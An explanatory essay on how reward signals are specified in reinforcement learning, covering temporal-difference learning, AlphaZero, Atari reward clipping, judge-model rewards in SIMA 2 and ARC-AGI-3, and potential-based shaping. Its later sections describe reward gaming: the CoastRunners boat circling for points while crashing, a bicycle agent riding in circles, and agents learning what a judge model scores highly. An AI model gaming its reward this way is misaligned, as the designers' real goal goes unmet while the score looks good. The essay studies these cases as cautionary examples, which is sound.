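# How reward signals are specified in games, animals and humans

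## What a reward signal is and who supplies it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most of a numerical reward. It grew partly out of the psychology of animal learning, and psychologists and neuroscientists now use its mathematics to describe how rats, monkeys and people learn from consequences. Programs that learn this way beat the best human players at backgammon, chess and Go. The theory deals with how to collect reward, but the source of the reward has to be settled before learning can start, by a programmer, the rules of a game or, for an animal, evolution.

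In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, what the reward function of a general, human-level learner would be, such as predicting the world or having some specific effect on it. Sutton replied that the reward function is "arbitrary". He said that in chess it is winning, for a squirrel it may have to do with getting nuts, and for animals in general it is avoiding pain and acquiring pleasure. He added that there should also be a part for the learner's increasing understanding of its environment, which he called a sort of intrinsic motivation.

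A win is an event defined by a game's rules, a nut is an object, pleasure is an experience, and a gain in understanding is a change in the learner. Each needs a different method to turn it into a number, and the resulting numbers may not belong on one scale.

"Arbitrary" here means that the learning methods work the same way whatever reward is chosen, not that every choice is equally good. Singh, Lewis and Barto similarly observe in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that the theory as a whole leaves the source and nature of rewards unspecified. Sutton also told Patel that, in reinforcement learning, the right thing to do is whatever gets reward. So a reward function cannot be wrong by the theory's own standards. Calling it wrong requires an outside standard, such as what the designer wanted or whether the animal survived.

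### The basic terms

The learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is called the environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, such as the position on a chessboard, and picks an action. It then receives a new state and a single number, the reward signal. The reward function is the rule that produces this number from states, actions or the whole history so far. Learning has to improve the policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

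A reward is a number that rates an action without identifying a better one. A chess program that loses gets −1, which doesn't show which of its forty moves was the mistake. *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a Communications of the ACM article on Turing Award winners Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, also distinguishes a reward or penalty from an instruction.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards at a discount:

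G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it arrives on the next step, 0.9 if it arrives one step later, and 0.81 if it arrives a step after that. The discount also keeps the sum finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, whereas without the discount the sum would be infinite.

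The value function, V(s), is a prediction: the return the agent can expect from state s if it keeps to its present policy. The agent has to learn it, and it could do so by waiting until the end of each game and averaging the results. There is a quicker way. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on, so a correct value should on average equal the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Any gap between the two is the reward prediction error:

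δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In this formula s is the state the agent has just left, s′ the state it has entered, and r the reward it received on the way. The agent then corrects its prediction by a fraction α of the error, the learning rate:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

A positive error means that things are going better than predicted. Many methods also use it to adjust the policy, by making the latest action more likely next time. This is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton helped to invent. Neuroscientists have since found something much like δ in the firing of dopamine cells.

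### A corridor with one reward

An agent walks along a corridor from state 1 to state 2 to a goal. It gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and nothing before that, then starts again at state 1. The discount is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. The values of states 1 and 2 begin at zero, and the goal's value stays at zero because the trip ends there.

| Trip | Step | Reward | Prediction error | New value |
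|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | state 1 to state 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | V(1) = 0 |
| 1 | state 2 to goal | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | V(2) = 0.5 |
| 2 | state 1 to state 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | V(1) = 0.225 |
| 2 | state 2 to goal | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | V(2) = 0.75 |

On the first trip, the step into state 2 has no effect. On the second trip, the same step, still with a reward of zero, produces an error of 0.45 because the agent now predicts reward from state 2. The prediction has moved one step back from the goal. Over many more trips, V(2) approaches 1, V(1) approaches 0.9, and the errors approach zero, although the goal still gives a reward of 1 every time.

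Suppose that after its second trip, the agent can choose in state 1 to walk on or stand still. The reward signal is zero for both actions, but walking on gives an error of 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45, and standing still gives 0.9 × 0.225 − 0.225 = −0.0225. An agent that adjusts its policy by the error will therefore learn to walk on.

This is why taking a piece can feel like progress in a game where only the result counts. Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, takes a rook, and raises the estimate to 0.8. With no discount, the prediction error is +0.3, which immediately reinforces the capture even though the reward for that move is zero. Sutton told Patel that in chess, a rise in the prediction reinforces the move that caused it. If the rook was bait, the prediction drops a few moves later, and over many games these drops lower the value of the position just after the capture.

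Patel had asked about the founder of a company, whose payoff may come once in ten years. Sutton answered that progress on the company works like capturing a piece in chess. That seems right, but the founder is a harder case than the chess player. The agent in the corridor had to reach the goal once before any earlier step could count as progress, and a chess program can play millions of games. Most founders have never sold a company, so their sense of being on track must come from generalising what they learned in other situations. Sutton said later in the same conversation that the field has no methods that are good at this.

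### Nuts, signals and predictions

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, uses the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's distinction between rewards and reward signals. In this usage, a reward is a thing or an event that an animal will return for, while a reward signal is something that certain neurons in its brain produce. In everyday speech, and often in psychology, "reward" means a thing, such as a biscuit or a bonus, but the r in the formulas is a signal. The same nut may produce a strong signal in a hungry squirrel and a weak one in a squirrel that has just eaten, and a signal can arise with no object present. When we say that "getting nuts" trains a squirrel, we therefore mean that the signal its brain generates when it gets one does.

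Pleasure is different again, since it is an experience and not a term in a learning rule. The distinction between reward and pleasure or pain came up when Sutton and Julia Haas, a researcher at DeepMind, discussed the subject in 2023, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. (The reward hypothesis is the claim that maximising one such number can express any goal.)

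The corridor has both primary and secondary rewards. The 1 at the goal is primary because whoever built the corridor fixed it, and learning doesn't change it. In an animal, evolution fixes the primary rewards. State 2 gives no reward of its own, but after one trip, arriving there has the effect of a reward because it predicts the goal. That makes it a secondary reward, and the value function stores the values of secondary rewards. They last only as long as the prediction holds. If the goal stops giving a reward after the second trip, V(2) falls from 0.75 to 0.375 on the next visit, then to about 0.19, and soon approaches zero. Psychologists call this process "extinction".

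Extrinsic and intrinsic rewards differ in what they are for. Extrinsic reward is for a particular outcome, like food or a win, while intrinsic reward is for the activity itself or for what the activity does to the agent's knowledge. The psychologist Harry Harlow introduced the term "intrinsically motivated" in 1950, after watching rhesus monkeys work for hours at mechanical puzzles that earned them nothing.

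Sutton's "increasing understanding" is an intrinsic reward. An agent can also learn how its world works without being rewarded for it, so the two are easy to confuse. Sutton told Patel that a learner builds its model of the world from everything it senses, and that reward is a small but crucial part of that model. Rewarding understanding gives the agent a reason to go where it can still learn something. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, cite an early proposal of this kind by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which the agent earns reward when its predictions improve rather than for merely predicting correctly.

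### Why intrinsic reward is not secondary reward

The two distinctions are separate, but the drive theory of the psychologist Clark Hull required something like merging them. In Hull's theory, bodily needs such as hunger and thirst create drives, and a fall in a drive reinforces behaviour. Everything else that motivates an animal does so because it has been associated with a fall in a drive. On this view, food and safety are the real rewards, and curiosity is a habit an animal picks up because looking around has so often led to food.

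The evidence went against the idea that exploring is only a secondary reward. Singh and colleagues list some of the findings: under certain conditions hungry rats explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, rats will cross an electrified grid to reach somewhere new, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. These findings show that the motive to explore is strong, but they do not by themselves show that it is unlearned, since a secondary reward can be strong too. Two further observations suggest that it is unlearned. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to connect exploring with the relief of hunger or pain. The chance to explore also stays rewarding without any new pairing with food, whereas a secondary reward fades, as state 2 did once the goal stopped giving reward.

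The second observation is the stronger one. Newborns look around while they feed, many times a day, so a follower of Hull could still argue that they learn to associate looking with food. It is much harder to explain how a learned prediction could keep motivating an animal when nothing ever confirms it.

Exploration still helps an animal survive by leading it to food and escape routes, which is probably why evolution made it rewarding. The dispute was about whether the link between exploration and these benefits was established during the animal's own lifetime or during its ancestors' lifetimes. Singh and colleagues conclude that it was mostly established in the ancestors' lifetimes, so they class intrinsic rewards as primary. Intrinsic rewards can therefore have secondary rewards of their own. If novelty is rewarding from birth, a door that has often opened onto unfamiliar rooms will become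 attractive, just as the rustle of a food bag does.

### Where the agent ends

The standard diagram of reinforcement learning shows the agent and the environment as two boxes, with rewards passing from the environment to the agent. It seems to suggest another definition, in which extrinsic rewards come from outside the agent and intrinsic ones from inside. The diagram is misleading as a picture of an animal, because an animal's environment does not send it numerical rewards.

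Singh and colleagues redraw the diagram by splitting the environment in two. The external environment contains the trees, nuts and hawks. The internal environment is the animal's own body, including the brain circuits that generate reward signals. The agent is only the part that learns and decides. When a squirrel eats a nut, the agent decides to bite, and the jaw, which is part of the internal environment, carries out the decision. The reward circuits then combine the taste with how hungry the squirrel is and send the resulting signal to the agent.

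The brain circuits that produce an animal's reward signal count as part of its "environment" because, by the usual rule, anything an agent cannot change at will lies outside it. A hungry person, for example, cannot decide to be full. If an agent could set its own reward signal, it would set it as high as possible and have nothing left to learn. Understanding the signal does not make it part of the agent, since someone may know exactly why sugar tastes good and still be unable to make gravel taste the same.

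With the boundary there, every reward signal an animal receives arises inside the animal, so "internal" cannot be what makes some of them intrinsic. Intrinsic and extrinsic signals also cannot be separated by what they depend on, because both kinds can depend on things inside and outside the agent. A food signal depends on the food and on the state of the stomach. A curiosity signal like Schmidhuber's depends on outside events and on how well the agent could predict them, and Harlow's monkeys needed an actual puzzle. For machines, Barto and colleagues point out that the reward signal may come from another agent watching from outside or from a mechanism that monitors the learner's own workings. The learning algorithm treats the number the same way in both cases.

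Moving the boundary between agent and environment can change the optimal value function, because values are defined only relative to where the agent ends. Jiang (2019) gives an example from programs that learn Atari video games from the screen. Most of them shrink the image before the learning network receives it, and one can count the shrinking as part of the environment or part of the agent. The program is the same either way, but the optimal value function will generally differ. For example, two screens that differ only in a detail the shrinking removes are two states if the shrinking is part of the agent, but one state if it is part of the environment. Singh and colleagues avoid this difficulty because the standard diagram already had the reward outside the agent, and they relabel only what surrounds the agent.

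## Rewards taken from the result or score of a game

Reward signals are easiest to find in games, because the designers have already decided what counts as doing well. The rules of chess define a win, and most older video games keep a score. Many newer games let the player explore and build without scoring either activity, and some recent games made to test AI hide the goal from the player.

### Win, draw or loss

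DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from one reward per game, which was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave the program the rules but no human games, openings or piece values, and it began by playing at random.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability p for every move and a value v, which predicts the result. Before each training move the program also searches ahead through 800 simulated lines of play, which produces better move probabilities, π. Once the game has ended with result z, training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

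l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the network's value for each position toward the game's result, the second pulls its moves toward those favoured by the search, and the third keeps the weights small. Suppose the network gave a position a value of 0.4 and the player to move went on to lose. The first term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96, and training lowers the value of that position, even if the position was good and the player made the mistake twenty moves later. Players still win more often from good positions than from bad ones, so these errors average out over many games.

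AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent was always as strong as it was. Every decisive game gave one side +1 and the other −1. A beginner who played only grandmasters would learn nothing from this reward, because every game would end in −1 whatever the beginner tried.

Even this reward involves choices, such as how much a draw is worth. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, a certain draw is worth as much as an even chance of winning or losing. Football leagues give three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss. Under that scoring, the even chance is worth 1.5 points on average and the draw only 1, so the same learning method would produce a player that takes more risks. Silver and colleagues also had to stop chess and shogi games that ran too long, and they scored them as draws.

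Because each game gives so little feedback, the program has to play many games. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training and 21 million games of Go in 34 hours, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. A result with three possible values carries at most 1.6 bits of information, so the chess games provided at most about nine megabytes of reward. AlphaZero still overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours, and the fully trained version lost none of the 100 games they played. But this kind of training requires a computer to simulate the game quickly and exactly, and nobody can simulate the founding of a company that way.

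The chess program Stockfish judged positions by features that people had chosen and weighted, such as material and king safety. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, nobody found similar rules of thumb that worked for Go, so Go programs had to learn the game, first from records of human games and later from self-play.

### Proofs and programs

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now learn mathematics and programming from a reward of much the same form. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this reward as R(s, g) = 1 if state s achieves the goal g, and 0 otherwise. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 2025 reasoning model, R1, largely with this kind of reward. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and earned a reward if its answer to a maths problem matched the known one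 or its code passed a set of tests.

Checking only the final answer can reward a lucky guess. A proof checker is stricter because it accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to check its work as it learned to solve math olympiad problems.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes reasoning tests for AI, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that current reasoning models can automate any field where the underlying model has enough knowledge and correctness can be checked exactly. It adds that building the checkers is expensive. With a checker, a model can even generate its own puzzles, attempt them, and train on the reasoning that passes the check. The foundation believes that AI developers did this, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests.

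Unlike self-play, training with a checker provides no opponent to keep the difficulty right. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.01 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. When p is 0 or 1, every attempt earns the same reward, so comparing attempts teaches the model nothing. Someone therefore has to choose problems that the model solves some, but not all, of the time.

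### Points

In most Atari video games the score changes throughout play, so the agent can receive rewards before the game ends. DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play dozens of these games from the screen, used the increase in score at each frame as its reward. However, *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that DQN clipped every reward to between −1 and +1.

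Rewards were clipped because games score on different scales, and larger rewards produce larger prediction errors and so larger corrections. *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets* (van Hasselt and Hessel, 2018) compares Pong, where each step brings −1, 0 or +1, with Ms. Pac-Man, where a single step can bring hundreds or thousands of points. A learning rate that suits one game works badly in the other. Clipping allowed the same settings to work for all the games.

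Clipping also changed the agent's objective. In Ms. Pac-Man a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost between 200 and 1,600, but after clipping each is worth 1. If chasing a 1,600-point ghost takes as long as eating ten pellets, the ghost is worth sixteen times as much as the pellets in the game's score, but a tenth as much in clipped reward. Van Hasselt and Hessel found that agents trained on clipped rewards ate pellets and never chased ghosts.

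Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so in principle it doesn't change which policy is best. Clipping instead turns the score into something close to a count of scoring events. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) points out that collecting many rewards regardless of their size is a good strategy in many Atari games, which is why DQN did well despite the clipping.

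van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) proposed a replacement for clipping, called PopArt, in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. PopArt keeps a running mean μ and spread σ of the returns that the network is learning to predict. The network learns a normalised prediction n, and the value in points is V = σn + μ. The difficulty is that whenever μ and σ change, every prediction in points would change too, including the good ones. PopArt therefore adjusts the network's last layer at the same moment, so that the new output is

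n′ = (σn + μ − μ′)/σ′

If the mean μ is 100, the spread σ is 50 and the network's output n is 2, the predicted value is 50 × 2 + 100 = 200 points. If the mean then rises to 150 and the spread to 100, the output n′ becomes 0.5, and the prediction is still 100 × 0.5 + 150 = 200. This keeps the network's numbers at a convenient size without changing the relative value of rewards, so a ghost is still worth 20 to 160 pellets.

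With PopArt instead of clipping, the agent hunted ghosts and scored higher. Van Hasselt and Hessel also describe a single agent that learned 57 Atari games at once, with a median score above the human median. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports that the same agent learned nothing on at least half the games without clipping or PopArt. In training across many games, PopArt gives each game about equal weight. The designers chose this weighting, since there is no rule for converting points in one game into points in another.

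*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports that PopArt helped an agent handle very large rewards but not very small ones in Catch, a very simple game. An ordinary agent plays Catch almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. When the experimenters multiplied all rewards by 1,000, that agent's score fell to 0.002, while an agent with PopArt scored 0.996. When they divided the rewards by 1,000, both agents played about as badly as chance.

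When points are too rare to learn from, designers add bonuses for exploring or intermediate rewards. OpenAI, for example, used intermediate rewards for the strategy game Dota 2.

### A model that judges the play

Game scores don't measure whether an agent has followed an instruction such as "find a campfire". Google DeepMind's November 2025 announcement, *SIMA 2*, introduced an agent that follows such instructions in three-dimensional games, using only the screen and a virtual keyboard and mouse. The agent runs on a version of Google's Gemini model. The SIMA Team's technical report, also titled *SIMA 2* (2025), describes two sources of reward. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, each task came with a function that checked success, and the team removed tasks that people could not finish in the time allowed. Commercial games rarely provide access to their internal state, so these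 automatic checks can often detect only what appears on the screen.

In the second stage, Gemini took over both the setting and the marking of tasks:

1. One Gemini model sees the current state of the game and proposes a task that the agent can probably manage.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, following a rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it took unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
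4. The agent trains on its scored attempts, and the task setter, which can see the scores, concentrates on weak skills.

People still shaped the reward, since the team adjusted the rubric until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos.

The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never trained on. At first the agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. The same model provided both these scores and the training reward, so some of the gain could come from the agent learning what that model scores highly. A separate trial, in which people gave the agent step-by-step instructions as it played, provides better evidence. The version that had trained itself, this time on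 tasks generated by Gemini, got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often such a judge is right on ten tasks in simulated control, robotics and Minecraft. For each task, they showed several image-and-language models 100 pairs of images and asked which image was closer to the goal, so guessing would be right half the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most reliable, with 70% to 91% correct depending on the task. GPT-4.1-nano was correct on 60% to 81%, and Gemma 3 was barely better than guessing. These are small or older models from 2024 and 2025, and they compared still images, so the figures do not measure the reliability of the judge in SIMA 2.

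A judge that is wrong a fifth of the time can still be useful. Chen and colleagues did not pay out its verdicts directly as reward. They used them to train a smaller network that gives each image i a score r(i), chosen so that the probability of the judge preferring image i to image j is

P(i over j) = e^r(i) / (e^r(i) + e^r(j))

Two images whose scores differ by 1 should thus split the judge's verdicts about 73 to 27. A second network compares the current image with one from 16 steps earlier and gives +1 for progress, −1 for a step back and 0 when it is unsure. The agent's reward is the average of the two. On the six tasks outside Minecraft, agents trained this way always succeeded. The Minecraft results were more mixed:

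| Minecraft task | Judge's accuracy | Success with judge-based reward | Success with reward only at the end | Success with hand-written step-by-step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 82% | 85% | 84% | 99% |
| Milk a cow | 78% | 95% | 37% | 38% |
| Shear a sheep | 80% | 70% | 47% | 67% |
| Hunt a cow | 76% | 52% | 15% | 58% |

Each success figure comes from only three training runs, so the small differences mean little. The gap on the cow-milking task is too large to dismiss and suggests that a noisy judge can work better than a reward that people wrote with full access to the game's internal state.

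Training on many verdicts helps only if the errors don't consistently favor the wrong image. CLIP, an older model that scores how well an image matches a text, was right on only 7% of the pairs for opening a drawer. Training on more of its verdicts would therefore reinforce the wrong goal.

### Games that hide the goal

In all these cases, someone told the agent or its judge what to aim for, but nobody tells the player in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It must discover what the keys do and what completes a level. The reward has the same form as AlphaZero's, since a level is either complete or not. However, AlphaZero knew the rules and could recognise a win while searching ahead, whereas the player in ARC-AGI-3 has to learn what counts as a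 win before it can plan toward one.

The score depends on the number of actions, so trying everything doesn't work. If a typical good first-time human player needs *h* actions for a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)², capped at 115%. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1%. People could solve all the games, while the best AI model scored 0.5% in March 2026.

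A model's judgement can fail here, as it did in one early attempt. *Sensi* (Arjmandi, 2026) had a language model grade, from 1 to 10, how well the player understood each aspect of a game, and let the player move on at 8. The player passed the whole curriculum in about 32 actions but completed no levels. It had misread what changed on the screen and built up a consistent but false account of the game. The judge was shown this account but not the game, and gave the account high marks.

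*Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, August 2026) presents a system of the same name in which a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes a small Python program that is tested against the game. One part of the program predicts the next screen after any action, and the other checks whether a screen counts as a win. Twin may not make a move until the first part correctly reproduces everything that has happened so far. The second part initially counts no screen as a win.

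To find a goal, Twin searches its own simulation for reachable screens that look like progress, such as one where a colour disappears. The language model then writes a rule under which such a screen would be a win. The rule must reject every screen already seen, since none of those ended the level. Twin plans the shortest route to the supposed win and plays it in the real game. If the level ends, the rule was right. If Twin reaches the predicted screen and nothing happens, it permanently discards that candidate. If the game departs from the prediction on the way, the simulation was wrong and the goal remains untested. In one game, the first guess, that the tiles on a card had to match the symbol at its centre, was correct.

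On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% playing directly, 61.1% inside Codex, OpenAI's standard coding tool, and 93.3% with Twin. Twin cleared 179 of 183 levels, and its first guess at the goal was right on 156 of those. It probably helps that people designed these games for other people to work out, so a model trained on human writing can guess fairly well what counts as a win. In one unfinished game, Twin's simulation made predictions that were 92.3% accurate, but Twin got stuck because it never worked out what the sixth level required.

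Newer systems have since completed the public set. In October, *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 100% with Claude Opus 5, using 57.4% fewer actions than first-time human players. VISTA gives the model images of the game, notes and a complete visual record of past screens, and the model reasons about the goal in ordinary language without writing a simulation. Another system, Tycho, also reached 100%, but with a simulation in code. Writing the win condition as a program is therefore one good way to find it, but it isn't necessary.

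The public games are easier than the foundation's private ones, and the foundation does not accept scores on the public games as a measure of general intelligence. Progress on the private games has also been fast. Skoutnev and colleagues cite a verified score of 30.2% in July 2026 for Claude Opus 5 playing directly.

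## Intermediate rewards and rewards that miss the goal

In the strategy game Dota 2, two teams of five heroes compete, and a team wins by destroying the "ancient", the main building in the enemy's base. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, took about 20,000 actions in a typical 45-minute game, whereas a chess game usually lasts about 80 moves. With one reward at the end, it is very hard to learn which of those actions won or lost the game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues therefore also gave rewards, called shaping rewards, for events that players generally agree are good, such as gaining gold or destroying a tower (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

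### The reward in Dota 2

Team members who knew the game chose the weights at the start of the project and later made only minor changes. These are some of them:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Taking the enemy ancient from full health to zero | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | every hero on the team |
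| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 | the hero |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | the hero |
| Dying | −1 | the hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero |

Winning brings a total reward of 10, about as much as 1,700 units of gold. The designers made the reward for a kill negative to offset some of the large reward from the gold and experience it also brings. Health counts for more when it is scarce, so a hero's reward falls by about 0.44 when it loses the last tenth of its health, compared with 0.10 for the first tenth.

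The program then subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. If one team earns 3 for a tower, each hero on the other team loses 3, so defending a tower is worth as much as destroying one. The subtraction also prevents both teams from gaining reward at the same time, for example by leaving each other alone to collect gold. Heroes grow much stronger during a game and would otherwise earn most of their reward near the end, so every reward except the one for winning shrinks by 40% for each ten minutes played.

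Rewards also have to be divided within a team. If hero *i* earns ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ is called "team spirit". In an early version, OpenAI raised τ from 0.2 to 0.97 during training. Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing. At 0.2 that hero receives 0.84 and each teammate 0.04, whereas at 0.97 the hero receives 0.22 and each teammate 0.19. A low value makes it easier for a hero to learn what its own actions achieve. A high value makes it worthwhile to help the team at one's own expense.

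In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment with reward only for winning or losing, to see how much the shaping rewards mattered. To their surprise, the program learned to beat a hand-written opponent consistently. It reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for that opponent and 254 for the version that beat OG. But it learned much more slowly than with shaping, and it played the opening less well than the fights near the end. That would be expected if predictions of reward spread backward from the result, as they did in the corridor.

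The two runs also discounted future rewards differently. The run with shaping had a time horizon of about three minutes, so a win 40 minutes away counted for less than two millionths of its value. Early in the game, that program was in effect playing for gold, health and towers. The run without shaping needed a horizon of an hour.

### When the bonus is worth more than the goal

An agent rewarded for collecting gold may never win the game. Suppose an agent starts at A, from which it can only step to B. From B it can return to A or step to a goal, which gives a reward of 9 and ends the episode (one run through the task). With a discount of 0.95 per step, going straight to the goal is worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, while walking back and forth is worth nothing.

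To encourage the agent, a designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step from A to B. The returns from A are now:

- finishing: 1 + 0.95 × 9 = 9.55
- circling forever: 1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.9025) = 10.26

An agent that learns better will circle more reliably. A bonus of 0.9 would have been harmless, because finishing would be worth 9.45 and circling 9.23. But when an agent gives more weight to the future, a smaller bonus is enough to make circling worth more than finishing. If the discount were 0.99, even a bonus of 0.2 would be too much, because circling would be worth 10.05 and finishing 9.11.

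In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. On each lap it earned reward while heading toward the goal and lost none on the way back. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

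OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, a boat in the racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more on average than human players.

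DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. According to OpenAI, however, the researchers used the game's own score, assuming it would reflect finishing the race, rather than adding the targets as a hint. So the main reward in the boat task was wrong, whereas the bicycle task had a sensible goal and a bad hint, and only bad hints have a general solution.

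### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of bonus that can never change which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which usually represents how promising the state looks. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives its normal reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent earns a bonus for moving to a more promising state and pays it back when it leaves. To see why this is safe, add up the bonuses on a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one as usual:

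[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, as do the two terms for s₂ and for every later state in the middle of the path. If the path ends after N steps and G is its return without bonuses, the return with them is

G′ = G − Φ(s₀) + γᴺΦ(s_N)

The agent cannot change Φ(s₀), because it starts in s₀. The last term is zero if the final state has a potential of zero. If the task never ends, that term shrinks toward zero as N grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's return therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

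In the example, suppose B has a potential of 1 and A and the goal have 0. The step from A to B now earns 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95, the step back earns 0.95 × 0 − 1 = −1, and the step from B to the goal earns 9 − 1 = 8. Finishing is worth 0.95 + 0.95 × 8 = 8.55. A lap is worth 0.95 − 0.95 × 1 = 0, so circling is worth 0 however long it lasts. Both values are the same as before the designer added any bonus, but the agent still gets an immediate reward for reaching B.

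It's easy to overlook the condition that the final state must have a potential of zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings, one worth 0 with a potential of 1,000 and the other worth 100 with a potential of 10. Entering the first brings 1,000γ and entering the second brings 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worthless ending whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, even if it stops only because time has run out, removes the problem.

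For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal, so that riding away would lose about as much reward as riding toward the goal had gained. Ng, Harada and Russell tested a similar potential in a grid where the agent had to reach the opposite corner and moves went astray a fifth of the time. They based the potential on an estimate of the steps remaining, and also tried half that estimate, since even an inaccurate potential leaves the best policy unchanged. They report that such potentials can greatly shorten learning. No potential would have fixed the boat's behavior, because the theorem preserves the best policy under the main reward. That reward was the game's score, and the best policy the agent found for it was to circle.

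By the theorem, this form is also necessary, but in a limited sense. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated machine learning, restates the result: if a bonus does not have this form, there is some environment and some main reward for which no policy that is best with the bonus is best without it. Such a bonus can still be harmless in some tasks, as the flat bonus of 0.9 was in the example, but the designer had to know the goal's value and the discount to be sure. The original proof assumed that nothing was known about which states can follow which. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the form remains necessary in certain cases where the designer knows some of this.

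Many practical rewards lack the guarantee. Berner and colleagues modelled the Dota 2 reward loosely on potentials and say that the guarantee does not apply to it. For example, a hero gets reward for gaining gold but does not lose that reward when it spends the gold. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) says the same of rewards that language models write for other agents. It warns that a bonus given at every step can give the agent a reason to delay finishing the task, and that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which path is best.

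*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) instead uses an image-and-language model to help produce the potential. If the model misjudges a state, the agent may learn more slowly, but the best policy stays the same, even if the potential changes during training.

### The hint as a first guess

A bonus that cancels out can still help because it changes what the agent expects early on. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) makes this precise for agents that learn Q-values, which are the returns they expect after taking each action in each state. It compares a learner that receives the bonuses with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its Q-values in state s.

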